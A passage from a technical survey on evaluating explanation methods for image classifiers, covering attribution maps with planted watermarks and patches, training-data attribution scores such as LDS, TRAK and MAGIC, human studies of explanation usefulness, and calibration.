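| Grad-CAM | Positive pixels, allowing for blur | Yes |

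The true background was almost black (20 out of 255 in each colour), so a small error in the baseline was enough to make Integrated Gradients fail. A comparison of methods on CIFAR-10 may therefore partly reflect their settings.

AttributionLab also checks pixel-removal tests. When the hand-set network ignored unfamiliar colours, the ranking of methods by insertion score correlated at 0.42 with their true ranking. After Zhang and colleagues made the network respond erratically to unfamiliar colours, as a trained network might, the correlation fell to 0.02. The correlation for deletion fell from 0.61 to 0.47.

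However, a colour counter with exact thresholds is not much like a trained classifier. A method that passes on the counter may still fail on a real network, and a gradient method that does poorly with sharp thresholds might do better on a smoother network.

### Watermarks that carry no information

A planted mark is usually easy to see, so a map may highlight it for that reason alone. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, tested this with 4,800 cat and 4,800 dog photographs of 128 by 128 pixels. They added a translucent watermark to different shares of the images in three training settings. In each setting, they trained 25 convolutional networks, using five random seeds for each of five data splits. The last three columns of the table give the AUROC for telling dogs from cats on each kind of test set.

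| Training setting | Dogs marked | Cats marked | AUROC, 80/20 test | AUROC, 50/50 test | AUROC, unmarked test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confounded | 80% | 20% | 0.923 | 0.790 | 0.863 |
| Balanced | 50% | 50% | 0.887 | 0.886 | 0.892 |
| No watermark | 0% | 0% | 0.847 | 0.871 | 0.898 |

The confounded networks relied on the watermark, since their AUROC fell from 0.923 to 0.790 when it no longer predicted the class. The balanced networks did about equally well on all three test sets.

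Clark and colleagues then computed maps for every test image with and without the watermark. They divided the average absolute attribution of the watermark pixels by the average over the whole image. In all three settings, this ratio was around 2 with the watermark and around 1 without it. The next table shows how much of the variation in the ratio each factor explains, for the confounded and balanced networks together.

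| Map | Watermark present or absent | Confounded or balanced training |
|---|---|---|
| Deconvolution | 61% | 2% |
| Integrated Gradients | 70% | 2% |
| Gradient SHAP | 68% | 2% |
| LRP-ε | 70% | 3% |
| LRP-αβ | 67% | 3% |
| Edge detector | 39% | 0% |
| The image itself | 51% | 0% |

Deconvolution is closely related to Guided Backpropagation, and Gradient SHAP is closely related to Integrated Gradients. The two versions of LRP pass the output score back through the network, dividing it among the inputs at each layer. All five gave the watermark only a tiny amount more weight when it had been useful in training. The networks trained without watermarks produced the highest ratios.

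Reversing the colour code, so that 0 meant bright and 1 meant dark, left the pictures and the networks' accuracy essentially unchanged. But with Gradient SHAP and LRP-ε, adding the watermark now lowered the ratio instead of raising it. Integrated Gradients did the same in two of the three settings. These methods depend on how far a pixel's value is from zero, so part of the effect comes from treating zero as the neutral value. Deconvolution and LRP-αβ still gave the watermark extra weight, probably because they respond to its edges.

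Clark and colleagues found a similar pattern when they changed the brightness of whole photographs of animals and vehicles. With every method except Deconvolution, brighter images got more attribution on the lightness channel, whether or not brightness had predicted the class in training.

They conclude that maps mainly follow visual salience. This is a serious failure for someone looking for shortcuts in a classifier, because a harmless watermark looks much like one that decides the answer. It is weaker evidence that the maps are unfaithful, since a balanced network may have to process the watermark to recover what lies beneath it. The networks trained without watermarks were also less accurate when half the test images had one, so the watermark did affect their output. Because the maps use absolute values, they don't show whether it counted for or against "dog". Zhou and colleagues also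 found no consistent increase in attribution as they made their marks more visible, except with SHAP on watermarks. Separating salience from faithfulness requires a direct measure of how much each network's output changes when the mark is removed.

### A 4 by 4 patch on CIFAR-10

A tester can build this measure into a small experiment with the 10,000 training images and 2,000 test images of cats and dogs:

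1. Keep each label with probability 0.75 and swap it otherwise, so that the animal alone allows an expected accuracy of at most 75%.
2. For the useful-patch arm, paint a 4 by 4 patch at a fixed position on every image now labelled "dog" and on none labelled "cat".
3. For the balanced-patch arm, use the same images and labels, but paint the patch on a random half of each class.
4. Train five networks from different seeds in each arm.
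5. Run every network on the test images with and without the patch, and record the accuracy and the change in the logits.
6. Compute maps for the same patched images on all ten networks, and find the share of absolute attribution inside the patch.

The tester has to complete step 5 before judging the maps. In the useful-patch arm, accuracy should be near 100% with the patches in place. If the network relies on the patches, removing them all should make it predict "cat" almost every time, and accuracy should fall to about 50%. If this doesn't happen, a map that doesn't highlight the patch may be right. The tester needs no fill rule because the original pixels are available and the network has trained on images without a patch.

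A uniform map puts 16/1,024, or 1.6%, of its weight in the patch, and a good map should put much more there. The patch raises accuracy by 50 points if it is added before the animal, from 50% to 100%, and by at least 25 points if it is added after, from at most 75% to 100%. The average gain is at least 37.5 of the total 50 points, so the patch should get at least 75% of the credit. Zhou and colleagues use the same calculation, known as the Shapley value. Because it is based on accuracy over the whole test set, it is only a rough guide to the map for one image.

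The table gives invented results for three maps.

| Map | Share in useful patch | Share in balanced patch |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 3% |
| B | 12% | 11% |
| Edge detector | 9% | 9% |

Map B gives the useful patch more than seven times the uniform share, but the share is almost the same in the balanced arm, so map B hardly distinguishes a patch that decides the answer from one that is only visible. If removing the balanced patch barely changes the logits, the 11% reflects visibility; otherwise it may reflect a real influence. Map A falls short of 75%, but it clearly depends on what the network learned.

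The patch's colour and position can also decide the result. Integrated Gradients with a black baseline would miss a black patch, even if the network depended on it completely. Repeating the experiment with bright, dark and low-contrast patches would reveal this. Grad-CAM's cells are coarse, so a patch inside one 64-pixel cell can receive at most about a quarter of that cell's weight. A fairer score for Grad-CAM counts the whole cell, which would receive 6.3% of the weight in a uniform map. The network may also detect the patch by its contrast with the surrounding pixels, so the score for finer maps can include a one-pixel border. The resulting 6 by 6 region would receive 3.5% of the weight in a uniform map.

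## Testing explanations that point to training images

Training-data attribution methods score training images instead of pixels. The scores are supposed to predict how the network would behave if it were trained on different data, so a tester can check them by removing images and retraining. For the same reason, retraining causes less trouble here than in ROAR. The test also needs no rule for filling in removed pixels.

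The check is practical on CIFAR-10 because small networks train quickly on it. In *Datamodels*, Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022) trained a ResNet-9, a small convolutional network, on half of the training images in 17 seconds on one graphics processor. At that speed, training the 500 networks of a typical test takes less than two and a half hours.

### The linear datamodeling score

The usual measure is the linear datamodeling score, or LDS, which Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, introduced. For one test image, the tester computes it as follows:

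1. Draw random subsets of the training set, each half its size.
2. Train several networks on each subset from different seeds and average their outputs for the test image. The output is usually the log-odds of the correct class, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$.
3. Predict the outcome for each subset by adding up the scores of the training images in it.
4. Rank the subsets by prediction and by outcome, and compute the correlation between the two rankings.

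A method's LDS is the average of these correlations over many test images. Park and colleagues used 100 subsets, five networks per subset and 2,000 test images.

In an invented example, a training set has six images with scores A = 0.9, B = 0.5, C = 0.2, D = 0.1, E = −0.3 and F = −0.6. The tester draws five subsets of three images and retrains the model on each.

| Subset | Sum of scores | Predicted rank | Log-odds after retraining | Actual rank |
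|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, D | 1.5 | 1 | 2.1 | 1 |
| A, C, F | 0.5 | 2 | 0.9 | 3 |
| B, C, E | 0.4 | 3 | 1.4 | 2 |
| A, E, F | 0.0 | 4 | −0.2 | 5 |
| D, E, F | −0.8 | 5 | 0.3 | 4 |

With $m$ subsets and a difference of $d$ between the two ranks of a subset, the rank correlation is

$$1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{m(m^2-1)} = 1 - \frac{6 \times 4}{5 \times 24} = 0.8.$$

The LDS depends only on order, so multiplying every score by 100 would leave it at 0.8 even though the predicted effects would be far too large.

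Five subsets are too few in practice. A random order would reach a rank correlation of 0.8 or more one time in fifteen. Using few subsets also biases the average correlation towards zero, and adding test images does not fix this. If the true rank correlation is 0.40 and the data are roughly normal, five subsets give 0.34 on average and 100 subsets give almost exactly 0.40. *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse, 2026) corrects for this bias. On CIFAR-10, 32 subsets with the correction were as accurate as 96 without it.

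### The ceiling from random seeds

Two networks trained on the same subset from different seeds give different outputs. Even scores that perfectly predicted the average outcome for each subset couldn't predict this scatter. Let $\lambda$ be the variance between runs on one subset, divided by the variance between the true averages of different subsets. With $R$ runs per subset,

$$\text{measured correlation} = \frac{\text{true correlation}}{\sqrt{1 + \lambda/R}}.$$

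Vary and colleagues found a median $\lambda$ of 3.43 for ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10. The seed therefore affects the output more than the choice of which half of the training images to use does. The table shows the resulting limit on the LDS, with the formula's result converted to a rank correlation.

| Runs per subset | Highest possible LDS |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.46 |
| 2 | 0.59 |
| 5 | 0.75 |
| 20 | 0.92 |

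An LDS of 0.27 with five runs per subset would be about 0.35 without the noise. The noise shrinks all methods' scores by a similar factor, so it seldom changes which method scores higher on the same networks. But it means scores from papers with different numbers of runs are not comparable.

With a fixed number of networks, training more of them on each subset means using fewer subsets. Vary and colleagues avoid most of this trade-off by estimating the noise from the spread between runs and correcting the correlation for it. On CIFAR-10 and two text datasets, two runs per subset were enough to reproduce the usual five-run score, with two to five times fewer networks in total.

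### Datamodels and TRAK

Ilyas and colleagues obtained their scores directly from retrained networks. They trained 300,000 networks on random halves of CIFAR-10, which would take eight graphics processors about a week at the speed they report. For each test image, they fitted a linear model, called a datamodel, that predicts the network's output from which training images were present. The datamodel's 50,000 coefficients, one for each training image, are the scores.

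On new subsets, the datamodels' predictions had a correlation above 0.99 with the averages of 100 fresh runs, pooled across all the test images. Some images get a high output whatever the subset, and this alone produces a strong pooled correlation. The LDS is stricter because it compares outcomes for one test image at a time.

TRAK replaces most of the retraining with calculation. It approximates the network with a linear model whose inputs are gradients, compresses the gradients with a random projection, and applies a standard formula for the effect of removing one training example. It then averages the scores from several networks. With 20 networks, TRAK had an LDS of 0.271 on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.199 for datamodels fitted to 5,000 networks. Datamodels can score higher than TRAK, but only when fitted to far more networks.

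Two older methods did much worse. Influence functions, which use the gradients and curvature at the end of training, scored 0.037. TracIn, which compares the gradients of training and test images at several points during training, scored 0.056.

*Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (2026) traces TRAK's errors to its separate steps. The removal formula adds almost no error. The linear approximation adds a lot but still separates influential images from unimportant ones. Projecting the gradients to too few dimensions can destroy that separation. The proofs are only a rough guide to CIFAR-10 because they assume fewer parameters than training examples, and a ResNet-9 has about 10 million parameters for 50,000 images.

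### Near-exact attribution for one network

The ceiling disappears if the question is about one particular training run. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, fix the starting weights, the order of the images and every other random choice, so the outcome depends only on the training data. They give each training image a weight $w_i$ that multiplies its loss during training. The weight is normally 1, and setting it to 0 removes the image. MAGIC then works backwards through every training step to find how the loss $L$ on the test image would respond to a small change in each weight. The predicted effect of removing a set $S$ is

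$$\Delta L \approx -\sum_{i \in S} \frac{\partial L}{\partial w_i}.$$

When Ilyas and Engstrom removed a random 1% of the CIFAR-10 training images, MAGIC had an LDS of 0.96, against about 0.25 for the best earlier methods. Part of the gap arises because MAGIC predicts the result of one training run, while TRAK predicts the average over seeds. But MAGIC also predicted the size of the change in loss almost exactly, while the earlier methods got the order of magnitude wrong.

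Chen, Golubovic and colleagues repeated the test in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026), with ten seeds and 300 retrained networks for each removal size. The table shows their results alongside those of Park and colleagues, which are in the first four rows.

| Method | Images removed | Seeds | LDS on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influence functions | Random half | Average of five | 0.04 |
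| TracIn | Random half | Average of five | 0.06 |
| Datamodels, 5,000 networks | Random half | Average of five | 0.20 |
| TRAK, 20 networks | Random half | Average of five | 0.27 |
| SPELL, 100 passes for 500 test images | Random 1% | Same as the original run | 0.45 |
| MAGIC, 500 passes for 500 test images | Random 1% | Same as the original run | 0.91 |
| MAGIC, 500 passes for 500 test images | Random 5% | Same as the original run | 0.78 |

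The two halves of the table measure different things, so comparing 0.27 with 0.91 overstates the progress. MAGIC's decline when 5% of the training images are removed instead of 1% is expected, because a straight-line approximation gets worse further from the original training set. The decline isn't inevitable, though, since Chen and colleagues measured an LDS above 0.99 at both removal sizes on a small language model that started from pretrained weights.

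MAGIC needs a separate backward pass for every test image, and each pass takes three to five times as much compute as training the network. Ilyas and Engstrom report 15 minutes per image on one processor, which comes to more than 100 days for the whole test set. SPELL, a method from Chen and colleagues, needs fewer passes because it runs each one on a weighted mixture of test images and estimates the individual scores from the results. It reaches half of MAGIC's LDS with a fifth of the passes.

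A method's influence scores can be accurate overall even when its LDS is low. With 100 passes, Chen and colleagues' other method, MAGE, reproduced MAGIC's full table of influences with a relative error of 16%, against 78% for SPELL, but its LDS was only 0.34. Test images with large influences dominate the relative error, whereas the LDS counts every test image equally.

MAGIC also requires smooth training, in which doubling a small change to an image's weight roughly doubles the effect. Many standard training recipes don't have this property, and *MathaMAGICal* (2026) also found that whether MAGIC's scores are valid depends on the recipe. One workaround is to train for a few hundred steps first and treat the result as the starting point, but the scores then leave out whatever the network learned in those steps. *How to sketch a learning algorithm* (Gunn, 2026) proposes a scheme that can make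 the prediction error as small as the user likes, though each halving of the error takes roughly four times the computation. The scheme relies on a stability assumption that Gunn has checked only on a tiny language model.

### Removing images until the prediction flips

The LDS adds up thousands of scores at a time, but a user will usually look only at the highest few. A second test concentrates on those:

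1. Take a test image that the network classifies correctly.
2. Remove the 10 training images with the highest scores, retrain several networks, and average the margin, which is the logit of the correct class minus the highest other logit.
3. Repeat with 20, 40 and more images removed, and estimate the number at which the average margin reaches zero.
4. Add 20% to that number as a safety margin, remove that many images and retrain to confirm that the prediction flips.

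A better method flips the prediction by removing fewer training images. Ilyas and colleagues ran this test on 300 CIFAR-10 test images. Using datamodels, they found sets of at most 250 training images (0.5% of the total) whose removal would flip the prediction for about half of the test images, and sets of fewer than 40 for a fifth of them. The best alternative they tried needed more than 600 images to flip that same fifth. Retraining confirmed the flip for over 90% of the test images. Park and colleagues later got similar results from TRAK with 100 networks, compared with 50,000 for the datamodels.

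These numbers are upper limits, since a smaller set might also flip the prediction. If all 250 images belong to the test image's class, that class loses 5% of its training examples, which could lower the margin no matter which images are removed. A control that removes 250 random images of the same class is needed to show how much of the effect depends on the scores.

Some versions of the test change the labels of the chosen images instead of removing them. Relabelling only 35 images was enough to flip half of the predictions, because a wrong label trains the network to give another answer. Results from the two versions are therefore not comparable.

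### Deleting a single image

Neither test shows what would happen if a single image were missing. Suppose two training images are near-copies, and the network classifies a test image correctly if it has seen at least one of them. Networks trained on random half-size subsets that include the first copy always classify the test image correctly. Those trained without it do so only half the time, when the second copy is present. The first copy should therefore get a large score in an LDS test. Yet deleting it from the full training set changes nothing, because the second copy remains. Such pairs matter on CIFAR-10. *Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity* (2025) used 1,000 trained networks to find images whose most influential neighbour was a near-duplicate.

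The effect of deleting one training image is difficult to measure directly because it is tiny. If log-odds vary between training runs with a standard deviation of 1, and deleting an image shifts their average by 0.01, the tester needs about 80,000 runs with the image and 80,000 without it for the shift to be twice its standard error. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (2024) reports that the LDS drops sharply when each subset leaves out only one example, and suggests that retraining noise hides the true effect.

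Deleting a single training example can have a real effect even when variation between training runs hides it. On a small regression task, *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025) found a correlation close to zero between the predicted and measured effects of single deletions. After averaging over very many runs, small differences between the deletions appeared, and the attribution method had predicted them.

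Using the same seed to train with and without the image removes some of the noise. *LoRIF* (2026) did this with a text model and 1,024 training sequences. For each of 50 seeds, it trained one network on all the sequences and 50 more, each on all but one, for a total of 2,550 runs. Training ResNet-9 that many times on nearly all the CIFAR-10 training images would take about 24 hours on one processor. However, removing one of 50,000 CIFAR-10 images probably matters much less than removing one of 1,024 sequences, so 50 seeds might not be enough.

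Adding up single-image scores can also miss joint effects. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) gives an example with four groups of training images, where the network succeeds only if it was trained on group 1 or 2 and also group 3 or 4. Four of the six possible pairs of groups succeed. Each group appears in half of the successful pairs and half of the failed ones, so knowing that one group is present doesn't help predict the outcome. No set of individual scores can be added up to predict which pairs succeed.

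### What a reader makes of a training image

Even a perfect score on both tests wouldn't show that anyone understands the prediction better. If it takes 250 images to flip a prediction, the five that fit on a screen are only a small part of the cause. Those five may also seem more convincing than they should, because people tend to look for visual resemblance, which Park and colleagues warn doesn't fully capture influence.

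People can also interpret the same training image in two ways. *Diagnosing AI Explanation Methods with Folk Concepts of Behavior* (2022) describes a hypothetical classifier that wrongly labels a lion as a non-carnivore, with a training image of a tiger given as the explanation. One reader may take the tiger as a similar case that the classifier handled the same way, and conclude that it gets tigers wrong too. Another may take the tiger as a cause, and conclude that the output for the lion would have been different without that image in the training set. Retraining without the image can test only the second interpretation.

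## Testing whether explanations and confidence help people

People can misread an attribution map as easily as a training image. If a map correctly shows that a network recognised a dog by its ear, the reader still does not know whether the ear's shape, its colour or its edge against the grass mattered, and so may be unable to predict the network's answer for the next dog. A map that people like can do more harm. If a network recognises ships by the water, as in the earlier example, a map that neatly covers the ship would look right and hide the fault.

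### Tasks and ratings

An explanation can help people in several ways that a tester can measure. Each measure has a loophole that the study has to close.

| Outcome | The participant's task | How a useless explanation can still score well |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the model | Say which class the network will give a new image | The participant names the object, and the network is usually right |
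| Judging an answer | Accept or reject the network's prediction | The participant accepts everything, and most predictions are right |
| Finding a planted fault | Say which feature the network relies on | The feature stands out without a map |
| Deciding together | Label the image with the network's help | The participant copies the network |

Many papers measure people's opinions instead. In *MorphoSHAP* (2026), participants saw a photograph with its correct label and chose the heatmap that gave the "clearest and most accurate explanation". They could judge clarity but not accuracy, because they couldn't know which pixels the network had used. In *Disentangling Hallucinations* (2026), 200 people named the class that a heatmap was about, so their answers could be marked right or wrong. The proposed method improved their accuracy, confidence and trust. But participants rated their trust after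 learning the right answer, so those ratings may partly reflect whether they had just answered correctly.

People can become more confident without becoming more accurate. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) gave people visual puzzles, then showed them an AI's answer, and finally an explanation of that answer. Their accuracy improved after they saw the answer and levelled off after they saw the explanation. Their confidence rose only after the explanation. Everyone saw the steps in the same order, so a third look at the puzzle may account for some of the extra confidence.

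Ratings are more useful when the tester can check them. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026), a study of skin images, compares participants' trust with the classifier's actual performance on the cases they saw. Participants receive a bonus for accurately estimating the classifier's quality.

### Predicting the model's answers

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) ran the best-known prediction study, *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, with 1,150 participants. In each of three rounds, participants studied five images with the network's predictions, then predicted its answers for seven new images. Some groups also saw attribution maps while studying, but nobody saw them during the tests, because a map can reveal the answer. One control group saw no maps, and another saw maps of whatever stands out in the picture, computed without the network.

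The three tasks each had two classes and about 30 people per group. In the first, the network told huskies from wolves by the background. The second used leaves from two plant families, and the third used two species of fox that the network often confused. In the husky and fox tasks, half of the network's answers were wrong, so a person who always named the animal correctly would score only 50%. The table shows the average accuracy over the three tests.

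| Shown while studying | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No map | 61.6% | 75.2% | 59.9% |
| Map unrelated to the network | 58.6% | 76.7% | 56.1% |
| Gradient | 65.6% | 84.8% | 60.0% |
| Integrated Gradients | 71.1% | 83.4% | 58.7% |
| SmoothGrad | 74.0% | 85.0% | 55.6% |
| Grad-CAM | 82.5% | 82.6% | 53.7% |

Grad-CAM improved accuracy by 21 points when the fault was a snowy background, but no method helped with the foxes. Colin and colleagues suggest that maps fail when the highlighted parts of the two classes look alike, because knowing that the ears matter doesn't help much if both kinds of fox have similar ears. This fits their data, but three tasks are too few to settle it.

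Methods with better deletion scores weren't more useful to people, and some of the best scorers were among the least useful. Deletion scores have faults, so this doesn't show that faithfulness is unimportant. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, avoided the problem by controlling how correct the explanations were. They showed 200 people wavy curves that each contained a peak or a valley, hidden among random bumps of similar size. A simulated AI classified each curve by that feature, and a heatmap marked where the feature was. For some groups, they shifted the heatmap so that it only partly covered the feature.

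| Overlap with the true feature | Accuracy in predicting the AI | Participants who could name the pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Guessing would give 50% accuracy. The difference between 100% and 85% overlap was inconclusive, with a 95% interval from a loss of 14.8 points to a gain of 1.7. Accuracy dropped clearly between 85% and 70%, and the last reduction in overlap made no meaningful difference. Even perfect heatmaps helped only some people. Participants' ratings of the explanations tracked their accuracy only in the group with fully correct heatmaps, so ratings would be a poor way to detect wrong heatmaps. The experiment used curves because people can often solve image tasks by recognising the object, so its thresholds can't be applied to photographs.

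### Accepting wrong answers

In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) tested whether explanations help people spot a classifier's mistakes. They recruited 950 people for 19 small studies, using bird photographs and ImageNet. In the bird studies, they hid the species names so that participants couldn't rely on what they already knew. When participants saw a bird, a prediction and its Grad-CAM map, they believed 72.4% of the correct predictions and 67.2% of the wrong ones.

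These figures show that people could barely tell correct predictions from incorrect ones, but they don't show that the maps caused people's trust. Testing that would require a comparison group that saw no maps. Kim and colleagues didn't include one because the names were hidden, so people without maps would have had nothing to judge.

In a harder test, participants saw Grad-CAM maps for four possible classes and had to pick the correct class. They succeeded 71.2% of the time when the network's prediction was right, but only 26.4% when it was wrong, close to the 25% expected from guessing. For ImageNet photographs, the figures were 51.2% and 30.0%. Participants still valued the explanations enough that, on average, they wanted a model without them to be 6.2% more accurate before they would switch to it for low-risk uses, and 10.9% more accurate for high-risk ones.

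A study of over-reliance has to report how often people accept right answers as well as wrong ones. As *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) points out, a person who rejects every answer never trusts a wrong one, but is no help either. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), on questions where the AI had low confidence and human judgement should matter most, participants adopted its suggestion 77.0% of the time when it was right and 61.0% when it was wrong.

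People can still agree with wrong predictions when they see uncertainty scores. *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* (2026) showed five medical experts small images of blood cells from the BloodMNIST dataset, each with a prediction and an uncertainty score. The experts agreed with wrong predictions in 12 of 30 responses. With so few responses, the true rate could easily be 25% or 55%, and the study had no comparison group without scores.

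### Making better decisions

*Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest recent evidence that explanations can reduce over-reliance. Its models first detect a few named features, such as a striped chest, and then predict the class from them. In two studies, 705 people either judged whether emails were honest or fraudulent, or decided which of two species the sparrows in photographs belonged to. The model was wrong on two of the ten items each person saw.

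On the emails, people were 76% accurate alone, 81% with the model's label and 83% when they also saw the detected features. The last two figures don't differ significantly, and the model alone was 80% accurate. But on the emails the model got wrong, seeing the features raised people's accuracy from 55% to 68%. Across both studies, the models helped people more than a label alone only when people found the task difficult, could easily recognise the features and changed them to see how the prediction responded. People who choose to change the features may already be more careful, which could explain part of the benefit.

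Heatmaps have helped in some practical settings. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) cites a study in which heatmaps helped factory inspectors find 93.0% of defects, up from 82.0%, without slowing them down. But results across studies are mixed. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026) lists several studies that found no benefit or a loss, including one in which AI predictions failed to improve the work of expert radiologists.

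Better calibration doesn't guarantee better decisions. *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues, 2026) describes one experiment in which people did better when the displayed confidence was skewed, and another in which confidence scores helped whether or not they were calibrated. How well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones may matter more. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) tests this with an assistant that is 55% accurate but has an error AUROC of 0.99. If people followed it whenever it was confident and were right half the time on the rest, they would reach about 0.55 + 0.45 × 0.5 = 78%, compared with 66% if they always followed an assistant that is 66% accurate.

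### What makes CIFAR-10 difficult

People recognise most CIFAR-10 images without help. Someone who ignores the explanation and names the object will correctly predict about 94% of the answers from a network with 94% accuracy, so an explanation can improve their predictions by at most 6 percentage points. Such a network also makes only 1.2 mistakes on average in a random set of 20 images, and 29% of participants would see none.

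The tester can address this by choosing images so that the network is wrong on a fixed share of them. If that share is 50%, people gain no advantage from naming the object. But people may trust a network less when it is wrong half the time, so a study of over-reliance should use a more realistic share, such as the 20% that Bogani and colleagues chose. Choosing images that the network gets wrong also tends to select mislabelled and unrecognisable pictures. The tester can remove many of these by keeping only images for which most CIFAR-10H voters chose the official label.

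Enlarged CIFAR-10 images are still too blurred to show fine detail, so maps that differ by a few pixels may be equally useful to people, even if one has a much better pixel-removal score.

Corrupting images makes them harder to recognise, so people need help. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) uses distorted photographs from 16 classes for this reason, and *Learning Personalized Decision Support Policies* (Bhatt, Chen and colleagues, 2023) uses corrupted CIFAR-10 images. In the second study, thirty people each labelled 100 images from five animal classes, with blur and noise making every class except birds hard to recognise. Participants either worked alone, saw a simulated model's answer, or saw the CIFAR-10H votes. The model was right only about cats and deer, and the votes were informative only for horses and frogs.

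In a study by Bhatt and colleagues, a program that learned which kind of help each person needed led to fewer errors than always giving the same kind. This result is a test of the program, because the researchers decided in advance where each kind of help would work. They showed participants no attribution maps. In their pilot, which used only three classes, participants worked out which classes were corrupted and used this to guess the answer. A study with corrupted images should therefore corrupt every class equally, unless the difference is part of the test.

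### Combining a classifier with recorded votes

A program can also combine a person's answer with the network's probabilities, so that neither has to judge the other. Nalisnick and colleagues examined a method that first counts how often people give each answer for each true class. If a person answers $h$, the combined probability of class $y$ is

$$\frac{c_{y,h}\,f_y}{\sum_k c_{k,h}\,f_k},$$

where $f_y$ is the network's probability for class $y$ and $c_{y,h}$ is the share of images of class $y$ that people call $h$.

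Suppose the network gives a picture a probability of 0.6 for cat and 0.4 for dog, and a person says "cat". If people say "cat" for 90% of cats and 10% of dogs, the combined probability of cat is 0.54/(0.54 + 0.04) = 0.93. This is correct if, among pictures of the same class, the person's mistakes are unrelated to the network's output. But both judgments are based on the same 1,024 pixels. If the network has already used all the information in them, the probability should stay at 0.6, and the formula counts the same evidence twice. A less confident network can partly offset this; if it gives cat 0.55 instead of 0.6, the combined probability falls to 0.92.

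Nalisnick and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10 by varying the temperature of a ResNet-18 and combining each version with one simulated human answer per image, drawn from the CIFAR-10H votes. They averaged the results over five runs. The temperature that gave the network the best calibration on its own didn't always give the best combination, and the same was true for noisy ImageNet photographs. On skin images, however, the best-calibrated network gave the best combination with a simulated expert who saw only the patient's records, and so had separate evidence. Anyone combining a network's output with human answers should therefore choose the temperature that gives the combination the lowest log loss.

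The CIFAR-10 experiment used simulated people, so it can't show how real people would respond to the network's predictions. The simulated people were less reliable than the real voters because Nalisnick and colleagues flattened the vote distribution with a temperature of 2. For an image with 49 votes for cat and 2 for dog, this raises the chance that a simulated person chooses "dog" from 4% to about 17%.

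### A study with two control groups

A tester could find out whether a new attribution map helps people to predict a CIFAR-10 classifier as follows:

1. Choose cat and dog images that the network labels "cat" or "dog", half of them wrongly, and remove those on which most human voters disagree with the official label.
2. Randomly assign each participant to one of four groups: no map, a meaningless map, Grad-CAM or the new map.
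3. Show 20 images with the network's answers and the group's maps.
4. Show 20 new images without maps or answers, and ask what the network will say.
5. Show another 20 images with the network's answers and the group's maps, and ask whether each answer is right.
6. Ask for ratings of clarity and trust only at the end.

The meaningless map should look like the new method's maps. The tester can use the method's map for a different image, choosing one that overlaps little with the correct map. Objects in CIFAR-10 are often near the centre, so maps for different images may highlight the same area. If people do better with the correct map than with no map, but no better than with the meaningless one, the correct map may only have made them look more carefully.

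The maps may all fail to help people with cats and dogs, as they did with the foxes. To check that the study can detect a benefit, the tester can repeat it with a network that relies on a planted patch faint enough that people without a map often miss it.

Baer and colleagues calculated that 50 people per group would usually be enough to detect a difference of 8.6 points. By the same calculation, detecting a difference of 5 points would take about 150 people per group, or 280 if scores vary as much as they did among the people who saw fully correct heatmaps. *DIVINE* (2021) included a study of influential training images that used the small pictures of FashionMNIST and had 10 people per version. With groups of that size, a study could reliably detect only differences of about 19 points or more.

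## Testing explanations and uncertainty together

An attribution map and a confidence score come from the same network, and often from the same ten logits. Correcting the confidence can therefore change the map and its score in a pixel-removal test, even when the network's predictions stay the same. Researchers have also combined the two kinds of method, some to find out how far to trust a map and others to find the pixels that make a prediction uncertain.

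### Calibration and the quality of maps

In *Calibrate to Interpret*, Scafarto, Posocco and Bonnefoy (2022) computed maps for five networks before and after correcting their confidence with temperature scaling or Dirichlet calibration. The networks classified CIFAR-100 images, dishes or birds. For one of the CIFAR-100 networks, temperature scaling cut the ECE from 20% to 4%. The deletion test used 2,500 images from each dataset and replaced removed pixels with blur. Since calibration usually lowers confidence, Scafarto and colleagues divided each deletion curve by its starting value so all the curves began at 1.

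A method called Meaningful Perturbation gained the most. It searches for a mask $m$ that hides little of the image $x$ but makes the probability of the class $c$ collapse, by minimising

$$\lambda\,\lVert 1-m\rVert_1 + \beta\,\mathrm{TV}(m) + p_c(x \odot m).$$

The mask is 1 where a pixel stays visible and 0 where it is hidden. The first term measures how much the mask hides, the second measures how ragged it is, and the third is the probability of the class on the masked image. After calibration, the method's maps had better deletion scores, were far smoother and changed less when the image changed slightly. RISE improved less, and plain gradients and Integrated Gradients hardly improved. Early experiments with Grad-CAM and two other methods also showed little effect, and Scafarto and colleagues left them out of the paper.

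Saturated confidence probably explains much of this. If an overconfident network gives a cat a probability of 0.999, hiding one ear may lower it only to 0.998, which gives the search almost no guidance. At a higher temperature, the same change in the logits changes the probability noticeably. But a higher temperature also shifts the balance between the three terms, as changing $\lambda$ and $\beta$ would. Scafarto and colleagues did not tune these settings, so calibration may partly have had the effect of tuning them.

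LIME, Shapley values and similar methods query the network on many images with some parts altered. Decker, Tresp and Buettner (2025), in *Improving Perturbation-based Explanations by Understanding the Role of Uncertainty Calibration*, argue that the network has to be calibrated on these altered images too. Let $f_S$ be its output when only the pixels in $S$ keep their values, and let $Y$ be the true class. They define the importance of $S$ as the reduction in log loss from showing $S$ instead of altering the whole image, and prove that

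$$\text{importance}(S) = I(f_S;Y) - \mathrm{CE}(f_S) + b.$$

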